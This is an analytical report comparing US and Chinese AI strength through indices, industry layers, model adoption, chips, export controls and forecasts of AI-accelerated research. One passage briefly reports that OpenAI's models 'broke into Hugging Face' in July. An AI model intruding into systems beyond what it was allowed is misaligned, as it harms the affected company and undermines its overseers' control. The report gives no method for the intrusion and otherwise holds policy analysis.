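The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China compiles its index with Peking University. The July 2026 edition covers 46 countries and uses 41 indicators in five groups: basic support, resources and environment, research, industry and applications, and international cooperation.

The Chinese index uses data for 2025, a year later than Stanford's, but the different years explain little of the disagreement. For 2024, the Chinese index put the United States 20 points ahead, while Stanford's put it 42 points ahead.

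The choice of indicators probably explains more. The Chinese index has a group of indicators for industry and applications. Stanford wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI, but left it out of the 2024 edition because the surveys covered too few countries.

This state institute has ranked the United States first in all seven editions, despite its obvious motive to flatter China. 刘 quotes one of its researchers, Li Xiuquan, as saying that China still has fewer highly cited papers at top AI conferences and less computing power, and that it is falling further behind in venture investment. The American lead fell from 22.0 points in 2023 to 18.0 in 2025. At that pace, China would need nearly nine more years to catch up.

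The institute also reports that leading Chinese models are 30.4% more efficient than American ones. It calculates efficiency by dividing a model's score on an intelligence index by the compute used to train it. This statistic is less useful because it favours small models from any country. A model with half the score and a tenth of the compute would count as five times as efficient, even if it were too weak for most work.

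Other indices measure different things. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) lists several, including one from the consultancy Oxford Insights on how ready governments are to use AI in public services. A country can score well on that index without being able to build a strong model.

### Rhodium's eight layers

Comparing ecosystems layer by layer avoids having to choose weights. In August 2026, Goujon and colleagues at Rhodium Group divided the AI industry into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and scored each from 0 to 4, mainly on market share. They compared China with a bloc they call the G7+, made up of the G7 countries, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

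| Layer | US | Rest of G7+ | China | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | China dominant | China refines most rare earths and makes most magnets |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | China leads | It has spare power stations |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 | G7+ dominant | It controls advanced factories, machines and design software |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | G7+ dominant | American firms spend far more on data centres |
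| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | Parity | The US leads at the frontier, China in cheap open models |
| Connectivity | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | G7+ slight edge | Each side dominates its home market |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | China dominant | It assembles most phones, computers, drones and robots |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | G7+ dominant | American platforms lead in social media and business software |

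Goujon and colleagues rate the two countries at "parity" in models because their score for this layer combines performance, where the United States leads, with adoption, where China leads. They accept Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail American ones by months, but Chinese models are ahead in downloads.

The scoring may also make parity easier to reach in models than in the other seven layers. In each of those layers, the three scores add up to 4 or less, as shares of a single market would. The scores for models add up to 5.4, which suggests that both sides can score highly at once.

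The layers themselves also differ. A lab can narrow the gap in models by inventing more efficient methods, renting chips abroad or distilling American models. None of this helps it make advanced chips, because that requires machines and materials that a few firms in G7+ countries control. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC alone has more than 11 times as much capacity for its most advanced processes as Huawei and SMIC have for theirs, which are a generation or more older. In cloud infrastructure, China's shortage of chips limits what its companies can build at home, and American pressure discourages other countries from buying Chinese systems.

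The American semiconductor score is barely higher than China's. Most of the bloc's strength is in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe. But the score averages manufacturing equipment, materials and fabrication, so it seems to leave out chip design, where American companies such as Nvidia are strongest.

Here too, the ranking depends heavily on the weights. If all eight layers counted equally, China would average 1.7 and the United States 1.3, while the whole bloc would average about 2.2. If only semiconductors, cloud, models and applications counted, the United States would lead China by 2.3 to 1.3. People who think of AI as software will therefore see an American lead, while those who expect it to be used mainly in robots and factories may see a Chinese one.

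Market share can also understate how much a small product matters. Optical fibre needs germanium, a metal produced in tiny quantities, and 79% of it comes from China. A shortage could delay data centres worth many thousands of times more than the metal. A shortage of the chipmaking machines that only a few G7+ companies can make could have a similar effect. An average across layers doesn't show that either side could disrupt the other's whole industry through a single layer.

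### What the usual indicators miss

China published the most AI papers in both journals and conferences in 2023. Counting papers gives a weak result the same weight as a breakthrough, so analysts also count citations. Citation counts can also mislead, since India ranked first in conference citations that year but has not produced a frontier model. The United States still leads China on the Chinese institute's narrower measure, highly cited papers at top conferences. None of these counts includes the work that leading American labs keep secret.

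Secrecy is a bigger problem when countries are compared by patents, because a company has to publish its invention to get one. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, notes that American labs protect their training methods, data and infrastructure designs as trade secrets. China's large lead in patents therefore doesn't show that its companies and universities know more than American ones about how to train a frontier model.

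The number of notable models is a better indicator of what labs produce. In Epoch AI's data, the United States led by 61 to 15 in 2023 and by 45 to 31 in 2025. Epoch AI includes a model if it set a record, received many citations, was widely used or had historical importance, so the count measures how many important models a country has rather than how good its best one is. A model whose authors work in both countries can count for both.

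Talent is harder to measure. LinkedIn profiles show who claims to have AI skills, but they do little to distinguish exceptional researchers from competent ones. National totals also depend on whether a Chinese researcher working in California counts as Chinese or American. Even a perfect count would partly reflect access to compute, because researchers prefer to work where they can run many experiments, and they learn more there. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gaps in talent, models and applications all come from its shortage of computing power.

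Private investment figures usually cover start-ups, so they leave out what Alibaba, ByteDance and Google spend on their own models. They also leave out government support. Luong reports, for example, that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half.

Capital spending includes the large companies, but estimates for China vary widely. Bloomberg Intelligence put 2025 spending at $350 billion or more for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, and at less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers, excluding ByteDance and Huawei. Bank of America put China's total at up to $98 billion. The American advantage was therefore about nine to one or less than four to one, depending on which Chinese figure is right.

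Energy is the indicator that most clearly favours China. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than twice what the United States will be able to supply. China has been adding about 100 gigawatts of coal power a year, and most of its coal plants run less than half the time. American companies face long waits for turbines, permits and grid connections.

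But Huawei's leading system in 2025 needed 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power. If that ratio holds, China's spare electricity will support only as much computing power as about 110 gigawatts of American-equipped data centres. That would still be enough to match the United States, so electricity is a potential advantage for China, but it doesn't yet have the chips to use it fully. In the United States, electricity could become the main limit on growth.

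### Who uses Chinese models?

Downloads are the best-known evidence that Chinese models are spreading. Goujon and colleagues at Rhodium count about 2.2 billion downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face between January and early December 2025, or 41% of the total, and 1.6 billion of American models, or 31%. Both shares are about twice those that Meinhardt and colleagues gave for the year to August 2025, probably because the two counts include different models or downloads. Rhodium, for example, left out downloads made more than a year after a model's release. China leads in both counts, but by different margins.

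China's lead in downloads also depends on one company, Alibaba, whose Qwen models accounted for more than 1.4 billion of them. Without Qwen, the Chinese total would be about half the American one. Download counts don't reliably measure how much a model is used, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated test may download the same model every night.

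Derivatives are new models that people make by adapting an existing one. They show a deeper kind of use because each takes some work to make, although for many that work may be little more than compressing the original. According to Luong, Hugging Face had more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026, the most of any model family. This count shows that developers like to build on Qwen, but it doesn't measure how many people use the derivatives.

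OpenRouter comes closer to measuring use, because it counts the tokens that models process. Chinese models ranked first and third on it in early October 2026, but its customers are not representative of all users. Developers who choose a service that lets them switch between models are likely to care more than most about price. The data also leave out firms that have settled on Claude and buy it directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider, people who use the ChatGPT app, and people in China who use a Chinese company's own app.

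Suppose OpenRouter handles 2% of the world's tokens, and Chinese models process half of those and 10% of the rest. Their worldwide share would be about 11%. OpenRouter's figures would be accurate for its own traffic, but applying them to the whole market would overstate China's share more than fourfold. If Chinese models had a large share of the traffic elsewhere, for example because of heavy use in China, OpenRouter's figures could instead be too low.

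A large share of tokens also brings in less revenue when the tokens are cheap. 刘 reports that leading Chinese models cost about a quarter as much per token as comparable American ones. At that ratio, Chinese companies with 60% of a market's tokens would earn 27% of its revenue. Chinese companies earn little or nothing when customers run their models on other companies' computers. Some have responded with licences that require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

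Weak revenue matters because each generation of models costs more to develop. Luong adds that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software and that the Chinese government subsidises access to models. Subsidies can raise adoption even when customers would not pay the full cost of the models.

Companies have reasons besides price to choose an open model. One is that nobody can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users days after its launch because of an export-control order. Safeguards on closed models are another reason. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face couldn't get help from closed models because of their safeguards, so it ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

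There is less evidence on use inside Chinese firms. The government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% of the economy by 2027, but Goujon and colleagues point out that the target is vague and hard to measure. A firm could count as a user whether its staff occasionally ask a chatbot for help or AI runs its production line. China shipped 88.7% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, according to the Chinese institute's figures. This is strong evidence that China can make them in quantity, but customers may be buying many of them for research or display.

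### Does adoption matter more than the best model?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power mainly by spreading through a whole economy. This takes decades, and the country that spreads the technology best gains more than the one that invented it. One of his examples is the United States in the late nineteenth century, which trained more ordinary engineers and mechanised more of its industries than Germany did, although Germany was ahead in much of science.

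If AI follows this pattern, a lead of several months in the best model should matter little compared with how many firms reorganise their work around AI and how many people know how to help them do so.

Even if adoption matters most, the United States could benefit more than China. In a 2023 article, Ding found that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy.

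Luong thinks China's strategy could work, and describes two loops that reinforce each other. In the digital loop, cheap open models attract users, who adapt and improve them, and the better models attract more users. In the physical loop, factories, logistics companies and robot makers use these models and produce data about the real world. Developers use the data to improve the models, which leads to more use. American export controls restrict the chips needed for the digital loop but do little to slow the physical one.

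Good evidence supports the first half of each loop. Developers have adapted Chinese models in huge numbers, and China has more factories that could use them than any other country. The evidence that the benefits return to Chinese labs is weaker. An American company that improves Qwen may keep the improvement to itself. A factory may also keep its data, particularly now that Chinese firms can record data as an asset on their balance sheets. Luong says only that such data "may compound" into an advantage.

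The physical loop could also run short of compute. Small models can run on a robot or a factory's own computers, but models that work alone on long tasks need large data centres, and China is short of chips for those.

Critics of the adoption view reply that some benefits go only to whoever has the best model. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that the most advanced capabilities may matter less in consumer products but are essential for businesses, where a smarter model produces more valuable work. If so, Chinese models could process most of the world's tokens while American companies earn most of the profit.

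Security is a stronger example. Goujon and colleagues argue that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a few weeks after Luong's paper came out, gave the United States an advantage that adoption could not replace. A country with the best model can find weaknesses in a rival's software that the rival can't yet find. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company 360, called this "one-way transparency". Similar advantages could appear in biology, chemistry or materials science, because Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from a general improvement in ability rather than special training.

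How much such an advantage matters depends on how long it lasts. Four months after Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to it on one hacking test, though a broader measure put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier. Half a year could be long enough to break into important networks or win a short conflict, but Ding thinks a technology needs decades to transform an economy. The two arguments could both be right because they concern such different periods.

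They conflict directly only if a short lead can grow into a long one. Leading labs already use their models to speed up development of the next ones. If this makes research much faster, the country with the best model could pull away before the other benefits from wider adoption. The leader would gain much less if chips, experiments or money limit the speed of research. Patterson, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) that the speed and form of AI's development are still too uncertain for anyone to say with much confidence which countries will benefit most economically.

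## Why does Paul Triolo think China's AI ecosystem is stronger than assumed?

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy in China, thinks outsiders underrate Chinese AI because they judge it by its best chip or model. He says that China has many capable labs, that its engineers get good results from weak chips, and that most customers don't need the world's best model. He also argues that American export controls have made parts of China's chip industry stronger.

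Triolo is an engineer by training who spent about three decades in government. He is now a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group and an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. His consulting work may give him an interest in the argument. In a July 2026 podcast interview, Differentiated Understanding's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, he said he spends every day helping companies cope with China's restrictions on rare earths, which he sees as a response to American controls. Such companies would benefit if both governments relaxed their restrictions. Triolo also wants the two countries to cooperate on AI safety and believes that talk of a race makes this harder.

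Triolo relies mostly on visits, conferences and private conversations. He can learn things this way that benchmarks don't measure, such as which companies are competing for factory capacity, but some of the people he meets are Huawei officials and chip companies with products to sell. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, had a similar problem when he toured Chinese labs in spring 2026. He told Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, that two to four communications staff would sit in on the meetings. None of this makes Triolo's claims wrong, and he himself provides some of the best evidence against his case.

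### Models: how many labs, and how far behind?

In the July interview, Triolo named DeepSeek, Z.ai, Anthropic and OpenAI as "the top four global frontier AI labs". As evidence, he cited GLM-5.2, which he said matched Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks. He suggested that Chinese models were only two or three months behind and asked whether a gap that small still mattered.

Other people who know the Chinese labs well disagree about the size of the gap and where it is heading. The table compares Triolo's estimate with those of Lambert and of Triolo's Asia Society colleague Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

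| | Gap in models | Basis | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo, July 2026 | Two or three months | GLM-5.2's benchmark results | Matters less as models become good enough |
| Graylin, spring 2026 | Two to three months | Unspecified market data | Down from 12 to 14 months |
| Lambert, spring 2026 | Six to nine months | Benchmarks | Likely to grow |

Lambert's range fits the government tests best. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro eight. In an October 2025 newsletter article, Triolo and the investor Ryan Cunningham argued that differences in how the models were deployed had skewed CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek. This objection seems strongest for the security tests, because a closed model comes with its developer's safeguards and a downloaded one may not. It does less to explain the lag in capability, which Epoch AI and UK AISI have also put at four months or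 more.

About a week after the interview, Moonshot, which Triolo had left out of his top four, announced Kimi K3. The model trailed the US frontier by one and a half to three months on the Artificial Analysis index and by about five months on the ECI. The estimate of "two or three months" is therefore defensible for one lab on one index, but too short for the two labs Triolo named.

Kimi K3 supports Triolo's claim that Chinese AI doesn't depend on DeepSeek. His newsletter described China's AI industry as "distributed and heterogeneous" in August 2025, and in the July 2026 interview he also named Alibaba, Meituan, Xiaomi and MiniMax. The Sinica podcast *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as the fourth arguably frontier-class Chinese release in a month. In *Eight Days in China*, White counted five major open releases around a single trip in April.

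However, a country with many labs doesn't necessarily have the best one. If it divides 100 units of computing power equally among ten labs, none of them can do a training run that needs 20. Lambert saw signs of this problem in China. One lab had spent so long on a single run that he thought a failure might have ended the company. The length of the run suggested to him that the lab's largest cluster was small. He thinks the Chinese labs could keep up for another year if they pooled their resources, but he doesn't expect them to.

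Having more labs increases the chance that one will find a better method. If five labs each have a 20% chance of a breakthrough in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. The others could then copy it, because Chinese labs publish much of their work. But the 67% figure assumes that the labs' chances are independent, and they all face the same chip shortage. Some labs also told Lambert that certain DeepSeek methods didn't improve their own models, so copying has limits. Having many labs makes it likely that at least one will be near the frontier, but does little to help any of them pass it.

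The field of Chinese AI labs may also be shrinking. Graylin writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai, featured far fewer models in 2026 than the 100 or more in 2025. Kuo (2025) put the 2025 number at over 1,500, so the count depends on what one calls a model. Having fewer labs with more chips each might help China at the frontier.

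### Chips: what counts as catching up?

Triolo acknowledges that Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but he thinks a fair comparison should cover the whole system, including the memory, the software and the connections between chips, where Huawei has long experience from its telecoms business.

Triolo's main evidence is what he saw at WAIC in 2026. Many more Chinese companies were offering clusters of AI chips than in 2025, including Moore Threads, Biren, Enflame and MetaX. They typically labeled the clusters as tested or "ready" for leading Chinese models. A Huawei engineer also showed him the Atlas 950, the company's planned system of 8,192 linked chips. Triolo thinks it could be a "game changer" once leading developers have tested it.

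But the conference displays don't prove that the products are in use, and Huawei had scheduled the full Atlas 950 for the fourth quarter of 2026. Triolo warns that the displays don't mean all Chinese labs train advanced models on Chinese hardware. He expects the first users of the Atlas 950 to be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies and telecoms operators. He thinks Moonshot will keep training its main models on Nvidia's chips if it can get them, because each chip is more powerful and researchers work faster with Nvidia's software.

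Graylin returned from the same conference less impressed by the hardware. People who work with Huawei's chips told him that they were about two generations behind, and one described them as "less than H100". He thinks linking thousands of them is an expensive but workable way to train models, but is much less effective at reducing the cost per token. Triolo expects the Atlas 950 to be especially useful for serving many users. Both could be right, because a large cluster can handle many requests even if each one costs more than it would on Nvidia's chips. The higher cost would still hurt Chinese labs, which win many of their customers on price.

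Triolo's most important concession is that China's chip supply is limited. "Their problem is they can't get the volume," he told Liu early in 2026, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. By July he was more hopeful and said that SMIC might double its capacity for advanced chips within six months. But he also said that Huawei, which used to get most of this capacity, now has to compete for it with start-ups such as Biren and large companies such as Alibaba. He had heard that SMIC cut one start-up's allocation after a larger company offered more money.

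Doubling production wouldn't bring Huawei close to Nvidia. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so doubling it would reach less than 8%, even if Nvidia's output stopped growing. Huawei would also need twice as much memory. Triolo thinks China can overcome the controls on memory somewhat more easily than those on processors, and Epoch AI's forecasts partly support this. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period, so Huawei would catch up much less in computing power than in memory.

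Triolo also mentions Huawei's plan to stack circuits vertically, which would bring components closer together without making them smaller. Huawei hopes this will match the results of a far more advanced manufacturing process by 2030, though Triolo says it's too early to tell whether it will. Epoch AI doesn't expect the first AI chip using this method until 2030, so the method can't ease the shortage before then.

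### Software and training

Triolo's visits provide better evidence about Huawei's software, because he can compare one year with the next. At WAIC in 2025, companies that offered AI services on Huawei's chips told him privately that the system was hard to work with. A year later he thought the gap with Nvidia was closing, although developers "still don't really want to" switch. He attributes the improvement to Huawei making its CANN software more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA, and to help from DeepSeek, whose engineers know how to program chips directly.

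His comparison with HarmonyOS is less convincing. Huawei built this operating system for its phones after the United States cut off its access to Google's mobile services, and Triolo thinks the experience taught the company how to attract developers. The interviewer, Grace Shao, objected that HarmonyOS is still far from dominant. Triolo conceded that AI software is much more complicated than a phone's operating system.

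Lambert's account supports Triolo on running models. Lambert found that every lab with widely used models had got them working on Huawei's chips. The two disagree about training. Shao quotes Lambert as saying that the only models trained on Huawei's chips are "tiny". Triolo says that Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on those chips, and points to Meituan's trillion-parameter model. If these reports are true, Lambert's statement is wrong or out of date. But neither example shows that a leading lab would choose Chinese chips if it could have Nvidia's.

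### The ecosystem: getting by without the best

Triolo's claims about the whole ecosystem are harder to test. He claims, for example, that Chinese labs have learned to manage with scarce compute. They can train models on Nvidia chips in Japan or Southeast Asia, run them on Chinese chips at home and make up for some of the shortage with more efficient methods. After WAIC, he predicted that the labs would have more access to Nvidia hardware abroad by the end of 2026.

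A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to reporting by The Information that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil now need a licence to host these chips for Chinese users, and existing sites have 90 days to get one. Japan is not among the five countries. Moonshot had relied on foreign data centres for the vast majority of its access to Nvidia's chips, including much of what it needed to train Kimi K3, and it has already dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. Triolo had said in July that Washington might close this route within about a year.

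The rule will test how adaptable Chinese labs are. Triolo wrote that Moonshot would move its main training to Huawei's new chips only once they had proved reliable or the supply of Nvidia chips had become too risky. Moonshot may now lose its Nvidia supply before the Huawei chips are proven reliable. If its next models keep pace anyway, Triolo's case will be much stronger. If they stall, much of what looked like Chinese adaptation will turn out to have been access to American hardware abroad.

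Triolo also argues that most useful applications don't need the most advanced model, and cites American companies such as Coinbase that use Chinese models. Lambert was sceptical in the spring because he found closed models better in general use, in ways that are hard to measure. He reasoned that companies with huge bills for Claude would switch if a model at 1% of the cost were really similar. The moves by Coinbase and DoorDash support Triolo, at least for simpler jobs.

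Lambert expects American labs to pull ahead in specialised work in law, health care and finance, because they can pay experts for training data that Chinese labs can't afford. Chinese models' poor results on tax work fit this prediction, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's high rank on general office work counts against it. A researcher in Beijing told Shao that Chinese labs wait two or three months for American labs' exclusive contracts for such data to end, then buy it for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. That delay would keep Chinese labs only months behind.

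Kyle Chan, the China specialist at Brookings, also thinks the frontier gap is too narrow a measure, but he puts more weight on China's limits. In Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, he argues that China is pursuing its own goals in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world, partly because its companies lack compute and capital. If compute and the race to human-level AI were all that mattered, he writes, the United States "would hold the decisive advantage". Triolo stresses how Chinese engineers are working around the shortage, while Chan focuses on how it has pushed China towards other goals. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a discussion between Chan and R. David Edelman, puts the United States ahead in large agentic models and China ahead in physical AI.

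Chan's idea of the ecosystem is also wider than Triolo's. In *What the U.S. Misreads About China’s Tech Rise with Kyle Chan*, he calls DeepSeek "the tip of the iceberg" and describes industries that help each other grow. For example, cheaper and safer batteries made Chinese electric cars more competitive, and the success of the cars led to better batteries, which drones and robots can also use. Xiaomi started with inexpensive phones, moved into electric cars and now develops language models. These links between industries explain China's strength in cars and robots better than its progress in language models, because better batteries don't help a lab train a model.

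Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese data and AI policy at Johns Hopkins University, also attended WAIC in 2026. Sinica describes the conference as showing an entire economy adopting AI, sector by sector. Sacks noticed that a robot dog that had only trotted around in 2025 could now do a flip, which shows that the machine has improved but not that any factory has a use for it. Triolo mostly skipped the robots and looked at the chip companies.

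Graylin offers more useful evidence on robots. More than 200 robotics firms exhibited, but he considers Unitree the only Chinese maker able to ship and support robots worldwide, and it still does about 80% of its assembly by hand. Unitree made between 5,000 and 10,000 full humanoids in 2025. Graylin says China's hardware advantage is real and durable, and that Washington underestimates it. But he would judge Chinese robots by their software rather than the number shipped, and he thinks the chip shortage affects software most.

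### Did export controls make China stronger?

Triolo agrees that the controls have slowed China's production of advanced chips, but thinks they have also strengthened the companies that supply its chip factories. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* describes how controls meant for a few critical technologies gradually spread to much of the semiconductor industry. American toolmakers had to withdraw their staff from Chinese factories, and by his account Chinese and Japanese competitors then got access to the American equipment and learned from it. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura now compete with American companies abroad. Triolo says Naura has qualified to supply TSMC, Intel and Micron, but he gives no sales figures.

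China might have pursued self-reliance even without the main American controls on AI chips, imposed in 2022, because the drive seems to have started earlier, partly in response to other American sanctions. Huawei launched its Ascend chips in 2018, according to Hugging Face. Kristy Loke, who contributed to the same WAIC collection as Triolo, traces the policy to that year. The United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, and within weeks Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for".

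Triolo's own account of Huawei also complicates his argument, because he attributes much of the company's skill in chip design to the years when it worked with TSMC and had access to foreign technology. The United States ended that partnership in 2020, and the controls then forced Huawei to apply its skill to older manufacturing equipment.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* finds that the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China hasn't visibly changed the country's push for its own chips and software. This weakens the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Triolo's explanation is that Chinese companies can't rely on American policy. OpenAI can plan to upgrade to Nvidia's next two generations of chips, but a Chinese company doesn't know what it will be allowed to buy after the H200. It therefore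 has a reason to invest in Huawei's chips even while Nvidia's are on sale.

According to Graylin and colleagues, critics of the controls similarly argued at WAIC that the United States can change its rules at any time, while China's successful workarounds become permanent. Supporters reply that the controls are buying time, since China isn't expected to produce a chip as good as the H200 until 2028, according to projections made for Congress. Graylin concludes that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly".

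## Why do others expect the US lead to last or grow?

Some of the most cautious forecasts for Chinese AI come from people who build it. In January 2026, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai spoke at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. The moderator asked a panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team said 20% and called that "already very optimistic", according to the translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

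eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributed the estimate to researchers from several companies, but Lin is the only speaker in the translation who gave a number. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, called the probability "quite high". Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, gave no probability, but had said in a speech at the summit that the gap "might still be widening".

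### The lab leaders' reasons

Lin's main reason was compute. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much as China. That is well above the sevenfold difference between the two countries, but the gap between individual companies could be that large. Huxiu cites a calculation that puts one company's compute, apparently OpenAI's, at the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's.

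Lin also said that American labs put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. If so, the gap in research compute is even larger than the gap in total compute, at least for Alibaba.

Lin saw designing models and chips together as one possible way out. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him what AI models would look like in three years, the time they needed to bring out a chip. Lin had no answer, and now regrets not pushing them harder. He thought scarcity might force Chinese companies to try again.

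Tang warned against judging the gap by open models. He said that China's success with them made people feel it had overtaken the United States, but that most American models were closed. This is a reason to doubt that the gap had narrowed as much as it seemed, but not evidence that it was growing.

Yao was optimistic because Chinese companies in manufacturing and electric cars had copied quickly and then improved on the original. He said once somebody had proved a method could work, Chinese researchers could usually reproduce it within months. He was less confident about problems nobody had solved, such as giving models long-term memory, because Chinese researchers tended to prefer safer projects. To lead, China would also need better chipmaking machines, better software for its chips and business customers willing to pay.

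If Yao is right about copying, Chinese labs could stay a few months behind for years without ever taking the lead. Lin's 20% is consistent with that, because the question was about who would be first, not the size of the gap.

The speakers had some reason to stress their difficulties. The moderator ended the panel by calling for more capital and compute for Chinese AI. But Z.ai had just gone public, and its founder had little to gain from telling new shareholders that the gap might be widening.

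### Could AI research widen the lead?

The main argument for a growing lead is that AI can speed up AI research. A lab with a better model does its research faster, so it builds the next model sooner, and that model speeds up the research again. This advantage depends on the best model a lab can use internally, even if the lab never sells it.

A head start in this process doesn't necessarily get longer. Take an invented case in which the leader's gains grow by about 40% every six months, and the follower repeats each step six months later:

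| Months from now | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 153 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 170 | 160 | 10 | 6 |
| 12 | 184 | 170 | 14 | 6 |
| 18 | 204 | 184 | 20 | 6 |

The gap in points nearly triples, but the lag stays at six months. Those six months would matter more because the leader could do much more in that time.

The lag grows only if the follower takes longer over the same steps, for example because it has fewer chips to run its AI researchers on. If each step took the follower nine months instead of six, it would reach only 170 after 18 months, leaving it 34 points and 12 months behind. The feedback argument for a longer lag therefore depends on China's shortage of compute, or on some other lasting disadvantage.

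On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecasts forward in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All contributors to the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. tilmanr and Schaeffer cite both publications as signs that powerful AI may come sooner than people had thought.

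Huxiu adds that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%. The average OpenAI researcher now gets 5.7 working days of work from AI agents each day, up from half a day.

These figures measure how much the labs use AI, not how much faster they have become. If Claude did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their previous speed, the project would take 74% as long, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. If that raised American progress from 14 ECI points a year to 19 while China stayed at 14, a six-month lag would grow to about seven and a half months after a year.

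**Evidence against.** In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment.

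Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if this help became important only recently, or if AI has been helping all along but new advances have become harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

Google's explanation for Argon is also discouraging for China. If the best American models are improving because of compute and investment, Chinese labs are at a disadvantage because they are short of both.

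None of this evidence compares the two countries. Chinese labs also use AI agents, including American ones, in their research, and nobody has published a similar estimate of how much faster this makes them. A speed-up at Anthropic would widen the American lead only if Chinese labs sped up less.

### The Council on Foreign Relations on DeepSeek V4

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw DeepSeek V4 as evidence in April 2026 that the American lead was holding. In the Council's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), he noted that DeepSeek's own paper put the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. He considered this broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

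McGuire thought the true gap might be widening because American companies were using AI to develop their next models. He cited the large gains that month by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. He also argued that DeepSeek still depended on American technology. US officials said DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and the company admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers.

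By July, though, another Chinese lab, Moonshot, had come closer. Its Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the ECI when it was announced, while CAISI had put V4 Pro eight months behind. The two figures come from different methods, but nothing in them suggests that the lead grew between April and July. McGuire himself wrote that V4 was only narrowly the best Chinese model, so its weaknesses were little evidence of what the other labs would do next.

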